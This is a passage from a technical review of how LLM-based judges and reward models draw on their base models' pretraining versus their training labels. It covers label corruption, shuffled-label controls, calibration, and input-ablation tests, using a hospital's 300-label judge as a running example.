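The raw log-ratio has a practical flaw. Suppose Gemma gives a junk token a probability of $10^{-12}$ and Llama gives it $10^{-8}$. The log-ratio is 9.2, although neither model would ever write the token. If a sensible answer goes from 0.1 to 0.4, the log-ratio is only 1.4. The team therefore multiplied by the average of the two probabilities, $p$ for the first model and $q$ for the second, to get the mixture-weighted log-ratio:

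$$\text{MWLR} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

The sensible answer now scores 0.35, and the junk token scores about 0.00000005. To check the measure, the team trained a copy of Gemma to favour ten words about authority, and those ten words ranked highest.

For the "greatest thing ever" question, "Freedom" was the highest-scoring token from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B, and "Love" was second from the bottom, just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of instruction-tuned Llama 3 models (1 to 70 billion parameters) with Gemma 2 models (2 to 27 billion), and the gap tended to grow with model size.

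It is less clear how the preference gets from these probabilities into a reward model. The scalar head is new and starts without a verdict from the base model, so the preference presumably carries over through the base model's internal features. Christian and colleagues leave the mechanism to future work.

### Training both models on the same preferences

The survey compared reward models that differed in size, developer and often training data. To control for these differences, the team trained its own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B. Every run used the same settings, including LoRA with rank 32, the Bradley-Terry loss and two passes through the data. The team trained models on Skywork, which had about 77,000 preference pairs, and on subsets of Unified Feedback with 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs. They saved the Skywork models every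 1,000 training steps and used each checkpoint to score the full vocabulary.

The gap between the two Skywork models was widest at the first snapshot and narrowed over the first four, so training on the same labels made the two judges more alike. The Gemma model's scores rose for agency words such as "choice" and fell for communion words such as "neighbors", while the Llama model's scores moved the other way. But the rankings settled about a third of the way through training, before either model had been trained on every pair once, and the remaining training did not close the gap.

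More training data reduced the difference between the Llama and Gemma models, and the source of the data mattered little. Christian and colleagues estimate that it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to mitigate the difference. Only one of their dataset sizes was above that number, so this is a rough estimate from a trend. It also depends on which base models are compared. Reward models the team trained from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct favoured communion even more than the Gemma ones did. Their gap to the Llama models did not narrow during training on Skywork, and it remained at the largest dataset size.

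Two public models still had a large gap between them after training on more than 630,000 labeled pairs. Their developers used the method from *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, which keeps the base model's text-generating head and so may preserve its preferences. The two models are therefore weak evidence about how ordinary training on that many pairs would affect the gap.

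Part of the lasting gap in the controlled runs could come from one model having learned less from the labels. The runs used identical settings, but a learning rate that suits one base model may be too low for another. The runs also used fixed random seeds, so they don't show how much the gap would vary by chance.

### From word rankings to accuracy

A judge's preference for "freedom" over "love" is weak evidence about whether it can spot a wrong diagnosis. Preference datasets mostly contain full answers to practical requests, so a one-word answer about the greatest thing in the world is far from the training cases. Under the linear theory, the labels should have little influence on how the judge scores such an answer, and differences between base models should be easy to see. The same two judges might agree much more on ordinary answers. The 2025 paper did find similar patterns in near-optimal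 answers of several tokens, but an automated search produced those answers, and they were not ordinary text either.

Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) measured how swapping the base model affects accuracy. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, they trained 40 chat models on the same small preference dataset, tuning the learning rate separately for each. Replacing the usual Llama base with the best model of similar size improved the RewardBench score by 3% to 14%. The base model contributed useful competence here, rather than the unintended leaning seen in the word rankings.

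*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) varied both the base model and the preference data, and found that their effects depended on the domain. In mathematics, the base model mattered most. Reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct outperformed even those built on 70-billion-parameter Llama models, and the choice of data showed no clear trend. In other domains the data mattered, with one preference mix helping with safety and staying on topic and the other with factual accuracy. A hospital might likewise find that how well its judge checks a drug dose depends on the base model, while how it weighs an incomplete explanation depends on the physicians' scores, though neither experiment tested this.

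### How much of the prior comes from pretraining

Swapping one instruction-tuned model for another changes both pretraining and instruction tuning. Ahrabian and colleagues kept pretraining fixed and varied only the later stages by starting from several versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Tulu 3 is a version whose developers released a copy after each later stage.

| Starting point | Overall accuracy | Safety | Reasoning |
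|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 72.9 | 64.7 | 79.1 |
| Meta's instruction-tuned version | 83.2 | 84.6 | 84.7 |
| Tulu 3 after supervised fine-tuning | 84.2 | 84.9 | 85.8 |
| Tulu 3 after preference training as well | 81.6 | 82.3 | 80.1 |

Instruction tuning added about ten points overall and twenty on safety, using examples that came from neither pretraining nor the task labels. A developer who swaps Llama Instruct for Gemma Instruct therefore changes the instruction tuning as well as the pretraining. For agency and communion, the match with the pretrained models' word probabilities suggests an origin in pretraining. Judgments about which answers are harmful may depend much more on instruction tuning.

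Eisenstein and colleagues isolated the effect of pretraining by training judges (reward models) on the same labels from base models that differed only in their pretraining seed. Each judge picked the best of several candidate answers, and the other judges scored that answer. Judges from the same pretraining run as the one that chose the answer gave it higher scores than judges from other runs did. This difference persisted from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Averaging five judges from different runs gave more reliable scores than averaging five from the same run, but some errors remained. For example, all five judges from different runs gave a good score to a long-winded reply that didn't answer the question. That error could have come from the labels or from the corpus that all the pretraining runs used, and changing only the seed can't show which.

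Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, studied the effect of the pretraining seed in a toy setting. They pretrained 278 small models on statements about the positions of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two cities, then fine-tuned each model to compute the angle between two lines joining pairs of cities. In each fine-tuning question, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. Median accuracy was 89% on new questions of the same kind, but on questions that mixed the two regions, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50% depending on the pretraining seed.

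They also tested the cause by training two of the poor models to reproduce a good model's internal activations, which raised their accuracy on mixed questions to 28% and 27%. Training them to reproduce the good model's outputs left accuracy at about 7%. Tasks about city coordinates are very different from judging, but the result suggests that two base models could give nearly the same zero-shot verdicts and still become quite different judges after training on the same labels.

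### Chat models and generative judges

Studies of chat models have reached broadly similar conclusions. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, with three seeds per combination. They then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number in the question. The models grouped more clearly by base model than by instruction data, as did public models built on Llama 2 and Mistral. The grouping was loose, though, scoring 0.10 by base model and 0.03 by instruction data on a scale from −1 to 1.

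In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025), Murthy, Zhao and colleagues worked in parallel with the 2026 reward-model study. They trained two base models (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) on each of two feedback datasets, using each of two training methods. At intervals during training, they asked each model what a speaker would say about, for instance, a friend's bad cake, and used the answers to estimate how much weight the model gave to being informative and how much to the listener's feelings.

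The largest shifts came in the first quarter of training. The feedback data moved both base models in the expected directions, and the dataset that emphasised truthfulness increased the weight on information. The two models mostly didn't converge, and Qwen kept giving more weight to information than Llama did. The exception came under PPO, a reinforcement learning method, where all four combinations of base model and dataset ended with similar estimates of how informative the speaker wants to appear. Every PPO run used the same reward model, built on Llama 3, so the shared reward model may have contributed to this similarity.

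Evidence on generative judges is thinner. Singh and colleagues tuned judges from Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B, using two training sets so that no judge would learn from responses written by its own base model. This was a sensible precaution because models can recognise and favour their own writing, but it means that judges tuned on different sets differ in both base model and data. Habibullah and colleagues came closer to changing only the base model, since all five of their exam graders learned from answers to the same exams, but good results on those exams don't rule out large disagreements elsewhere.

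A generative judge may well keep more of its base model's leanings than a reward model does, because it can already produce verdicts before fine-tuning. It could also lose some of those leanings faster if the labels directly contradict its initial verdicts. Training different base models on the same few hundred labels, with everything else held fixed, would help settle this.

### What the counts mean for a judge with 300 labels

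It took roughly 100,000 pairs of general preference data to shrink a difference that the data did not target, so that figure is not a minimum for training a useful judge. A few hundred labels aimed at one criterion can have a much larger effect on how a model applies that criterion. For example, Christian and colleagues trained a copy of Gemma to favour authority with 360 examples, each pairing a question about the best thing with one of ten words such as "respect" or "obedience". After 50 passes, the model answered every held-out version of the question with one of those words. The model was a text generator rather than a judge, and the held-out questions were close paraphrases of the training ones, but replacing "Love" as its top answer took far fewer examples than the smallest reward-model run used.

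A judge could similarly learn from the hospital's 300 scores how much credit to give a half-supported diagnosis. Those scores are unlikely to remove a preference that the scored answers rarely involve, such as one for reassuring language over advice that leaves the decision to the patient. If training on 77,000 general pairs only partly removed a preference the pairs didn't target, training on 300 scores from a narrower task will probably remove less of it.

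This is an extrapolation, however. The smallest run in the controlled experiment used 13,000 pairs, more than 40 times as many as the hospital has. The first snapshot of the Skywork models came after 16,000 pairs. With the same batch size, two passes over 300 labels would give fewer than 40 training steps. After so few steps, a new scalar head might still produce fairly noisy scores, which could hide both the base model's preferences and the physicians'.

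The hospital could run its own comparison of base models at little cost. Suppose an engineer fine-tunes two base models on the same 300 scores, with three random seeds each, and has all six judges assess 1,000 new answers. If judges from the same base disagree on 5% of the answers and judges from different bases disagree on 15%, the extra ten percentage points reflect the choice of base model. The physicians could then score some of the answers on which the two groups disagree to see which group's verdicts are closer to their own.

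## Training the same base model on different labels

Swapping the base model can show which tendencies remain after training on the labels. The reverse experiment keeps the base model and changes the labels, either by making some of them wrong or by using fewer. A judge that learned everything from its labels can stay accurate even when many of them are wrong, so a small change in accuracy does not show that the judge ignores its labels.

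### Swapping preferred and rejected answers

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which people marked the better of two AI replies. Wu swapped the preferred and rejected replies in a random 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the 160,800 training pairs, and tested all the models on the same 8,552 pairs with their original labels. The base models were DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters), trained with five seeds per condition, and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion parameters), trained with three.

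The reward margin, the average lead of the preferred reply over the rejected one, fell steadily as the share of swapped labels grew. According to a fitted curve, the margin halved at 16.3% swapped labels for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. DeBERTa's accuracy changed much less, falling by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped and by 4.5 points with 30% swapped, when it was still above 61%. With 50% swapped, it had fallen 17.4 points, to chance.

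Individual verdicts changed more than accuracy did. The DeBERTa models trained with 10% of labels swapped disagreed with the model trained on clean labels on about 11% of test pairs, and those trained with 30% swapped disagreed on 20%. Most of these changes cancelled out in the accuracy score because some corrected errors and others introduced them. Part of the 11% may be ordinary variation between training runs, because two models trained on the same clean labels would also disagree on some pairs.

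### Why accuracy can stay high when labels are wrong

Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B with probability $p$, and an experimenter flips each label with probability $\varepsilon$. The observed preference for A becomes

$$p' = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)$$

If A is truly preferred to B 80% of the time and 30% of labels are flipped at random, A is labeled the winner with probability $p' = 0.7 \times 0.80 + 0.3 \times 0.20 = 0.62$. A Bradley-Terry reward model that fits these labels perfectly scores A above B by the log-odds, $\log\big(p'/(1-p')\big)$. The flips shrink this gap from 1.39 to 0.49, so the judge still picks A. The preference disappears only when 50% of labels are flipped, and it reverses above that.

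By the same formula, the lead halves at a flip rate of 22% for a true preference of 0.80, about 15% for 0.95, and close to 25% when people are almost evenly divided. DeBERTa's 16.3% is within this range, and Gemma's 32.6% is above it. Gemma's higher figure doesn't show that pretraining supplied the rest of the margin, because the margin also depends on how closely each model had fitted its labels by the end of training.

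Random flips do reduce accuracy when labels are scarce. Flipping a fraction $\varepsilon$ of labels multiplies the average signal in a label by $1-2\varepsilon$ but leaves its random variation about as large. A label on a nearly even preference therefore carries only $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ as much information, or 16% at 30% flips. At that rate, Wu's 160,800 pairs would carry about as much information as 26,000 clean ones, which is still plenty. The hospital's 300 labels would be equivalent to about 48, so its judge might lose much more accuracy.

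Both explanations therefore predict high accuracy at 30% corruption. Their predictions differ at 50%, where a judge unaffected by its labels would stay accurate. Wu's models fell to chance, so their ability to pick the better reply depended on the labels. The judges still relied on the base models' features, so this result doesn't mean the base models contributed little.

The calculation covers only random flips. Wu also swapped every label in a chosen 30% of pairs, taking either the close calls (the pairs with the smallest margins) or the clearest cases. Swapping the close calls removed nearly all of the reward signal in both base models, while swapping the clearest cases left it largely intact. The DeBERTa models reversed the clean model's verdict on 40% of test pairs when the close calls were swapped and 23% when the clearest cases were. If people also make most of their labelling mistakes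 on close calls, a random-flip test would underestimate the damage. But the result is surprising, because a wrong label on a clear case should push the scores further in the wrong direction than one on a close call, so it needs replication before anyone relies on it.

### What remains when the labels carry no information

When 50% of the labels are swapped at random, the longer reply wins about as often as it loses, so the labels can't teach a preference for length. Yet Wu found that the scores were still ordered partly by length. The Spearman correlation, which uses only ranks, peaked at 0.39 at this level of corruption, so the ordering by length was stronger than with clean labels. The size of the increase is unclear because the clean-label figure, 0.16, is a Pearson correlation, which measures how well a straight line fits and isn't directly comparable. The Pearson correlation rose to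 0.29 at 30% corruption and fell back to 0.15 at 50%.

The correlation between length and score most likely comes from the base model, whose features presumably make length easy for even a poorly trained head to pick up. The direction of the correlation could be due to chance, in which case judges trained with some seeds would favour longer replies and others shorter ones. The correlation also pools replies to different prompts. Because the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't constrain comparisons between prompts, the correlation is weak evidence that the judge would choose the longer of two replies to the same prompt.

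*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes a similar experiment with a larger base model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, and labels from −3 (a strong preference for one answer) to 3 (a strong preference for the other). Average accuracy on RewardBench fell from 84% with the original labels to 76% with half of them replaced by uniformly random ones, 72% with three quarters replaced and 53% with all replaced. Random replacement is milder than swapping because a random label is sometimes right, so replacing three quarters of the labels weakens the average preference about as much as swapping 37.5% of them.

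The run trained on fully random labels did not score at chance in every category. It scored 67% on RewardBench's reasoning pairs and 40% on the safety pairs of another test, RM-Bench. Because there was only one training seed, the model may have picked up an arbitrary preference, unrelated to quality, that happened to favor the right answers in one category and the wrong answers in the other.

### Learning the scale and learning to tell good from bad

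The number of labels matters as well as their correctness, but more labels can improve a judge's scores either by improving how it ranks answers or merely by correcting its scale. Suppose an untuned judge ranks the hospital's answers exactly as the physicians do but scores each one two points too low. Its average error is 2 and its rank correlation is 1. A few labels are enough to correct the scale and remove the error, without making the judge any better at telling good answers from bad.

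Ranking can also stay accurate when the labels give the wrong strength of preference. In another condition, *Beyond Binary Preferences* moved every label one level up or down at random. This changed the recorded strength of each preference but rarely its direction, and RewardBench accuracy was 85%, about the same as with the original labels.

*Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) shows that a judge can learn a grading scale from a few labels. A language model wrote small programs to grade search results, using human labels as examples rather than as training data. Sixteen labels per search topic raised agreement with human graders by 0.10 to 0.17 on Krippendorff's α. More than half of the gain came from the first four labels, one for each grade. The labels also removed most of a bias towards high grades, probably because they showed where the graders drew the lines between grades, which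 the written guidelines did not specify.

A direct way to separate the two kinds of gain is output calibration, which leaves the judge unchanged and learns a mapping from its rating probabilities to human ratings. Calibration can correct a judge that is too harsh or too confident, but it has no access to the answer itself. Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026), in *Human-Residual Steering*, compared it with two methods that can use more of what the model computes. Steering keeps the judge's weights frozen and changes its activations at one layer:

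$$h'(x) = h(x) + \alpha\, V a(x)$$

Here $h(x)$ is the original activation vector, the columns of $V$ are a few learned directions (usually eight), and $a(x)$ is how far to move along each for case $x$. A small linear layer computes $a(x)$ from the activations and the judge's initial ratings, and $\alpha$ sets the overall strength. The other method was LoRA fine-tuning, which trained about 88 times as many parameters.

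Lyu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B as the judge and measured the distance between its predicted ratings and the spread of individual human ratings, averaged over 14 benchmarks. The distance was 0.565 for the untuned judge, 0.377 after the best calibration method, 0.352 after steering and 0.338 after LoRA. Calibration alone achieved more than four fifths of LoRA's improvement.

The labels also improved the ranking. On the 11 benchmarks with ordered ratings, the average rank correlation with human scores rose from 0.449 to 0.579 with steering and 0.630 with LoRA. Shifting or stretching the scale can't produce such a gain. Both methods used full training sets, though, with up to 14,190 labelled items. On the smallest sets, which had 216 chatbot replies, steering clearly improved the ranking of overall quality (0.548 to 0.697) and engagingness (0.685 to 0.794) but barely changed the ranking of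 how well replies used the context (0.614 to 0.618). A few hundred labels may therefore improve a judge's ranking on some criteria and not on others.

With only 100 training items, steering and LoRA had little or no advantage over calibration. In the scores below, a lower number means the predicted ratings match individual human ratings more closely.

| Task and number of training items | Untuned | Calibration | Steering | LoRA |
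|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLASK (answers scored on specific skills), 100 | 0.960 | 0.557 | 0.566 | 0.575 |
| SummEval (coherence of summaries), 100 | 1.095 | 0.611 | 0.576 | 0.602 |
| DynaSent (sentiment of sentences), 100 | 0.728 | 0.501 | 0.505 | 0.510 |
| DynaSent, 1,000 | 0.728 | 0.491 | 0.482 | 0.451 |

On all three tasks, calibration with 100 items came within 0.011 of its score with the full data, while steering and LoRA continued to improve on DynaSent with more data. The comparison also favours steering and LoRA, the more flexible methods, because they used the full validation set to choose when to stop training. For DynaSent, this set added thousands of labelled items to the stated 100.

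Steering did not transfer well beyond what it learned about the scale. Lyu and colleagues trained each method on one of seven five-point benchmarks and tested it on the other six. The average score, where lower is better, was 1.096 for the untuned judge, 0.732 for calibration, 0.786 for LoRA and 0.850 for steering. When both were trained and tested on the same benchmark, steering had scored 0.473 and calibration 0.489. One transfer worked almost perfectly, from the fluency of summaries to their factual consistency. But about 85% of the human ratings for both criteria were 5, so the judge may have carried over little more than a tendency to give top marks.

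For each test item, the team also calculated the change in activations that would best reproduce the human ratings. These changes cut the average distance to 0.179. This doesn't show that the base model already contained the human judgement, because the team used the test ratings to calculate the changes. With only three to six possible ratings, a well-chosen change can produce almost any output.

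### Soft prompts and scale errors

Soft prompt tuning also leaves the model's weights frozen. It trains only a short sequence of vectors placed before the text's word embeddings. Janusko and colleagues trained 32 vectors for each model and criterion on 9,615 rated chatbot replies, far more than the few hundred labels a typical new domain has. Agreement with the human ratings improved in all 12 combinations of model and criterion. The smallest Qwen model, which had been giving nearly all replies the same low scores, improved the most. Its agreement on toxicity rose from −0.75 to 0.74.

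Most of such a gain can come from correcting how the model uses the scoring scale. The full annotation guideline alone raised Llama 3.1 8B from −0.54 to 0.64 on toxicity. The soft prompt brought it to about 0.75, so the 9,615 labels added roughly 0.11. They may have taught the model to distinguish levels of toxicity better, to place the boundaries between scores more accurately, or both.

The team also tested random, untrained vectors. These sometimes did better than the worst untuned judges, presumably because any disturbance can stop a model from giving everything the same score. Trained vectors did better than random ones in nearly all cases, which shows that the labels mattered. But a developer who compared the tuned judge only with the untuned one would overestimate the labels' effect.

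The toxicity prompts also raised agreement on ToxiGen, a set of short texts unrelated to online shopping, where the best model reached 0.62. Three of the four untuned models had negative agreement there, so part of the improvement could come from the same correction to how models read the scale. A model that has learned that 5 means harmless can apply that in any domain.

### Specialising a judge with 200 to 500 labels

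Pairwise verdicts avoid the problem of scale because the judge only names the better answer. Qian and colleagues first trained Qwen3-14B as a general judge, using written discussions among several strong models. They then specialised it with LoRA on 200 to 500 labelled pairs from datasets related to each of four benchmarks. Accuracy rose from 74.5% to 77.9% on JudgeBench, from 91.3% to 93.3% on RewardBench, from 87.5% to 90.0% on RM-Bench, and from 45.6% to 46.7% on PPE, a test of human preferences. These figures exclude verdicts that a program couldn't read, so better formatting doesn't explain the gains.

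It is less clear that the gains reflect better judgement of content. On JudgeBench, accuracy rose by 3.5 points, but the share of pairs that the judge got right in both answer orders rose by only 1.6 points. For some datasets, the team had another model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, write the incorrect answers. A judge could partly learn to recognise that model's style, which would be a shortcut that comes from the labels.

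Besides the human labels, the judge learned from discussions that the panel of strong models wrote about each labelled pair. The team kept the discussions that reached the labelled verdict. They tested the effect of such discussions in the general training stage, where Qwen3-14B scored 72.3% on RM-Bench before training, 76.3% after training on verdicts alone and 83.8% after training on the discussions. Qian and colleagues leave training on verdicts alone in the specialisation stage to future work, so the contribution of the 200 to 500 labels themselves is unknown.

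### A shuffled-label control

The hospital can check what its labels taught by training the judge again on the same answers with the scores shuffled among them. Shuffling keeps the prompts, the score format and how often each score occurs, but breaks the link between each answer and its score. *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026) describes this control for labels written by a teacher model. It also describes a stricter version that balances case difficulty and changes exactly half of the labels.

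If the training set has several answers to each question, the engineer should shuffle the scores within each question. This removes only the information about which answer is better, so the set still shows which questions are hard. For pairwise labels, the equivalent is to choose the winner of each pair at random. The shuffled runs need the same number of training steps as the real ones. If the engineer instead picks the best checkpoint using correctly labelled cases, that choice gives the shuffled model some information from the true labels.

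The untuned judge should be tested on the same pairs. The accuracies below are invented, and they assume that random guessing would be right 50% of the time and that an unreadable verdict counts as wrong.

| Untuned | True labels | Shuffled labels | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 82 | 70 | The true labels taught the judge to tell good answers from bad |
| 70 | 82 | 81 | The gain came from something both label sets share, such as the verdict format |
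| 70 | 71 | 70 | The labels had little effect on which answers the judge prefers |
| 70 | 71 | 52 | Shuffled labels overwrote the base model's judgement, while the true labels preserved or replaced it |

The last row follows from the linear formula. If the base model scores a training answer and a test answer at −0.4 each, and the two have a similarity of 0.9, the tuned test score is −0.04 + 0.9 × the label. A random label of +1 or −1 therefore determines the verdict, and almost nothing remains of the starting score. The gap between training on true labels and training on shuffled ones would overstate what the labels added to the base model, so the engineer should compare the judge with its untuned version instead.

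In the third row, the true labels may have had no effect on accuracy because they agree with the base model. Training again with every label reversed would help to test this. If accuracy stayed near 70%, the labels would have little effect on the verdicts at that training length. If it fell well below 50%, the labels could largely determine the verdicts, even though the true labels changed few of them.

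A new scalar head has no verdicts from before tuning to compare with, and its accuracy should average about 50% across runs with shuffled labels. Probes on frozen models behave the same way. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), shuffling the labels reduced probe accuracy on a three-way task to 33%, which is chance. If shuffled runs are consistently better than chance, the likely causes are a leak of true labels or a bias inherited from the base model that happens to match the test labels.

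### How many runs and test cases

A shuffled-label test needs more than one run because chance results vary widely in small datasets. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) reports 100 shuffles for each of several classifiers of brain-wave recordings. A classifier that distinguishes two forms of dementia scored 0.67 with the true labels. Its shuffled runs averaged 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.11, and about one in ten scored at least 0.67.

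If the real run beats all $m$ shuffled runs, the p-value is $1/(m+1)$, so at least 19 shuffles are needed to reach the usual 5% threshold. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) used ten shuffles for each of four combinations of text generator and dataset. The real preferences produced a larger gain than any of the shuffled ones, but with ten shuffles the p-value for a single combination can't be lower than 0.09.

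Training on the true labels also requires several seeds. In the soft-prompt experiment, the standard deviation of agreement across seeds was at most 0.015 for Qwen 3.5 9B but reached 0.09 for Llama 3.2 1B. With three seeds for each of two methods, the standard error of the difference between their averages would be about 0.01 for Qwen and 0.07 for Llama. Three seeds per method could be enough to detect a gain of 0.05 with Qwen, but even ten would probably be too few with Llama. Five is a reasonable start, with more if results vary widely between runs.

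More seeds can't make up for a small test set. When two judges assess the same cases, the number of cases needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% threshold is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{7.8\, d}{\Delta^2}$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in accuracy and $d$ is the share of cases on which exactly one judge is right. If $d$ is 20%, a ten-point gain takes about 160 test cases and a five-point gain about 630. Several answers to one question count for less than the same number of answers to different questions. Very small differences are hard to detect even in large tests. With 8,552 pairs, Wu's paired test caught the 0.9-point drop from 10% corruption in only 64% of comparisons.

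Each specialisation run took Qian and colleagues about five minutes on eight H200 GPUs, so five runs on the true labels and 19 on shuffled ones would take about two hours on similar hardware. The hospital's main expense is therefore likely to be the time physicians spend scoring several hundred test answers.

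## Removing or moving surface cues in the input

A judge can pass a shuffled-label test and still have learned a shortcut. If the answers physicians accept tend to be longer, shuffling the scores breaks their link to length as well as to quality, so the gain from the true labels could come from either. To find out which parts of a case a judge uses, researchers alter the case instead of the labels. Input ablation removes part of what the judge reads, such as the question or the rubric. Other tests keep the whole input but move or reword one suspected cue.

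### Predicting labels from half the input

Much of the method comes from research on natural language inference, where a model decides whether one passage (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained classifiers that read only the hypothesis. On six of ten datasets, these classifiers did significantly better than always giving the most common label, which they shouldn't be able to do without the premise. On SNLI, which has about 550,000 pairs, accuracy was 69.0%, compared with 34.3% for the most common label. On another dataset, it was 86.6%, compared with 80.6% for the best published result.

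Poliak and colleagues point out that a classifier can do this by learning statistical quirks of the dataset, such as words that appear mostly with one label, or by using background knowledge. One dataset contains the hypothesis "People raise dogs because dogs are afraid of thieves", which most readers would reject without seeing any premise. A pretrained model might reject it using knowledge from pretraining, but it could learn the dataset's quirks only from the labels. The 2018 classifiers started from word vectors and did no better than chance on that dataset. Newer classifiers, such as the one in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), start from a pretrained model, so both sources can contribute to their scores.

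If a model scores well when given only half the input, the dataset contains a cue. The survey *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020) notes that such a score doesn't identify the cue. It also doesn't show that a model trained on the full input uses the cue. According to *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), Srikanth and Rudinger raised this second limitation in 2022 and proposed testing full-input models on altered examples instead.

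A score near chance doesn't prove that the data are free of cues either. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) shows this with a dataset in which one code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis identify the label only when combined. A classifier that reads one passage stays at chance, but a model that reads both can score 100% without doing any inference. Something similar could happen at the hospital if physicians tended to accept answers that repeat the wording of the question, because neither the questions nor the answers alone would reveal that pattern.

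### Deleting the question from a trained judge

An experimenter can also delete part of a trained judge's input at test time, which tests the judge itself and not just the dataset. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) did this with reward models for mathematics, which estimate the probability that a worked solution is correct. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote several solutions to each problem, and a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model picked one. The scores below are percentages correct, averaged over four benchmarks.

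| What the reward model read | Best of 4 solutions | Best of 16 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Question and full solution | 66.2 | 66.5 |
| Full solution only | 65.3 | 66.1 |
| Question and second half of the solution | 64.4 | 65.5 |

When the reward model chose among 16 solutions, deleting the question from its input lowered the score by only 0.4 points. But the reward model added only 2.1 points to the 64.4 that the solution-writing model scored without any selection. With four solutions, deleting the question removed half of the 1.8-point benefit.

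Xu and colleagues found that changing the numbers in the question, or pairing solutions with other questions, moved reward models' scores more than deleting the question did. A reward model that ignored the question would not have reacted this way. They conclude that these models check whether the input is consistent and don't really work through the problem.

Another, less worrying explanation is that a worked solution usually restates the numbers and the goal, so a reader can often check it without the question. All 16 candidates also answer the same question, so the question seldom helps to choose between them. Deleting it would matter more if some candidates had correctly solved a different problem. In any case, the experiment had no comparison with the base models, so it can't show whether this way of judging came from pretraining or from the correctness labels.

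### Splitting a reward by whether it needs the prompt

A reward model can score two answers differently for reasons unrelated to the prompt. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) kept pairs of answers from a public reward model's training data and replaced their prompts with others from the same data. The gaps between the two answers' scores stayed centred on their original values. This is compatible with the mathematics results, since a wrong question can lower both answers' scores without changing the gap much.

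The team divides the gap $\Delta r$ for answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ to prompt $x$ into two parts:

$$\Delta r(x, y_1, y_2) = \Delta r_{\text{related}}(x, y_1, y_2) + \Delta r_{\text{free}}(y_1, y_2)$$

The prompt-free part is the number that, once subtracted, leaves the reward model with no average preference between the two answers:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sigma\big(\Delta r(x, y_1, y_2) - \Delta r_{\text{free}}(y_1, y_2)\big)\Big] = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

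The average is over prompts, weighted by how likely each is to have produced these two answers. Suppose three prompts are equally likely and the gap is 3 under the actual prompt and 2 and 1 under the others. The prompt-free part is 2, which leaves 1 for the prompt-related part. If the gaps were 3, 0 and −3, the prompt-free part would be 0 and the whole gap of 3 would depend on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry loss is the same in both cases, so ordinary training does not favor the second.

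Mao and colleagues tested the split on a dataset they had built so that the longer answer won 80% of the time. During training, the prompt-free gap grew quickly in favour of longer answers. This preference probably came from the labels, where the team had put the imbalance, although the base model's features may have made length easy to learn. The team then trained mainly on pairs with small prompt-free gaps, which raised average RewardBench accuracy from 50.6% to 55.8%.

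A preference that doesn't depend on the prompt isn't always a shortcut, because a fluent answer deserves a better score than gibberish under almost any prompt. The split also assumes that the two parts are additive, which Mao and colleagues give as its main limitation.

The opposite assumption, that a good answer should closely reflect its prompt, also has exceptions. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a decoder to reconstruct a representation of the prompt from the answer alone, then used the reconstruction error as an extra signal in reward-model training. RewardBench accuracy rose from 83.2% to 86.8%. But the decoder alone was near chance at telling preferred answers from rejected ones, and refusals of harmful requests could be scored as off-topic. The team therefore switched the signal off for pairs in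 which the preferred answer seemed much less related to the prompt than the rejected one.

### Removing the rubric

Experimenters can also remove the rubric from the input. If a zero-shot judge does equally well without it, the judge's prior may already contain the standard the rubric describes. Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, tested this on eight datasets with human ratings. They gave each judge a generic request to rate quality, the name of a criterion such as "coherence", or a full rubric that defined the criterion and each score. They report average correlations with the human ratings.

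| Judge | Generic request | Criterion name | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |

GPT-4 Turbo gained almost nothing overall from the full rubric once it had the criterion's name. On one criterion, whether a chatbot's reply was grounded in the facts it had been given, its correlation fell from 0.365 to 0.318 with the rubric. Phi-3 Medium was the only judge whose average fell. Llama 3 8B gained clearly, which suggests that its prior was further from the human standard.

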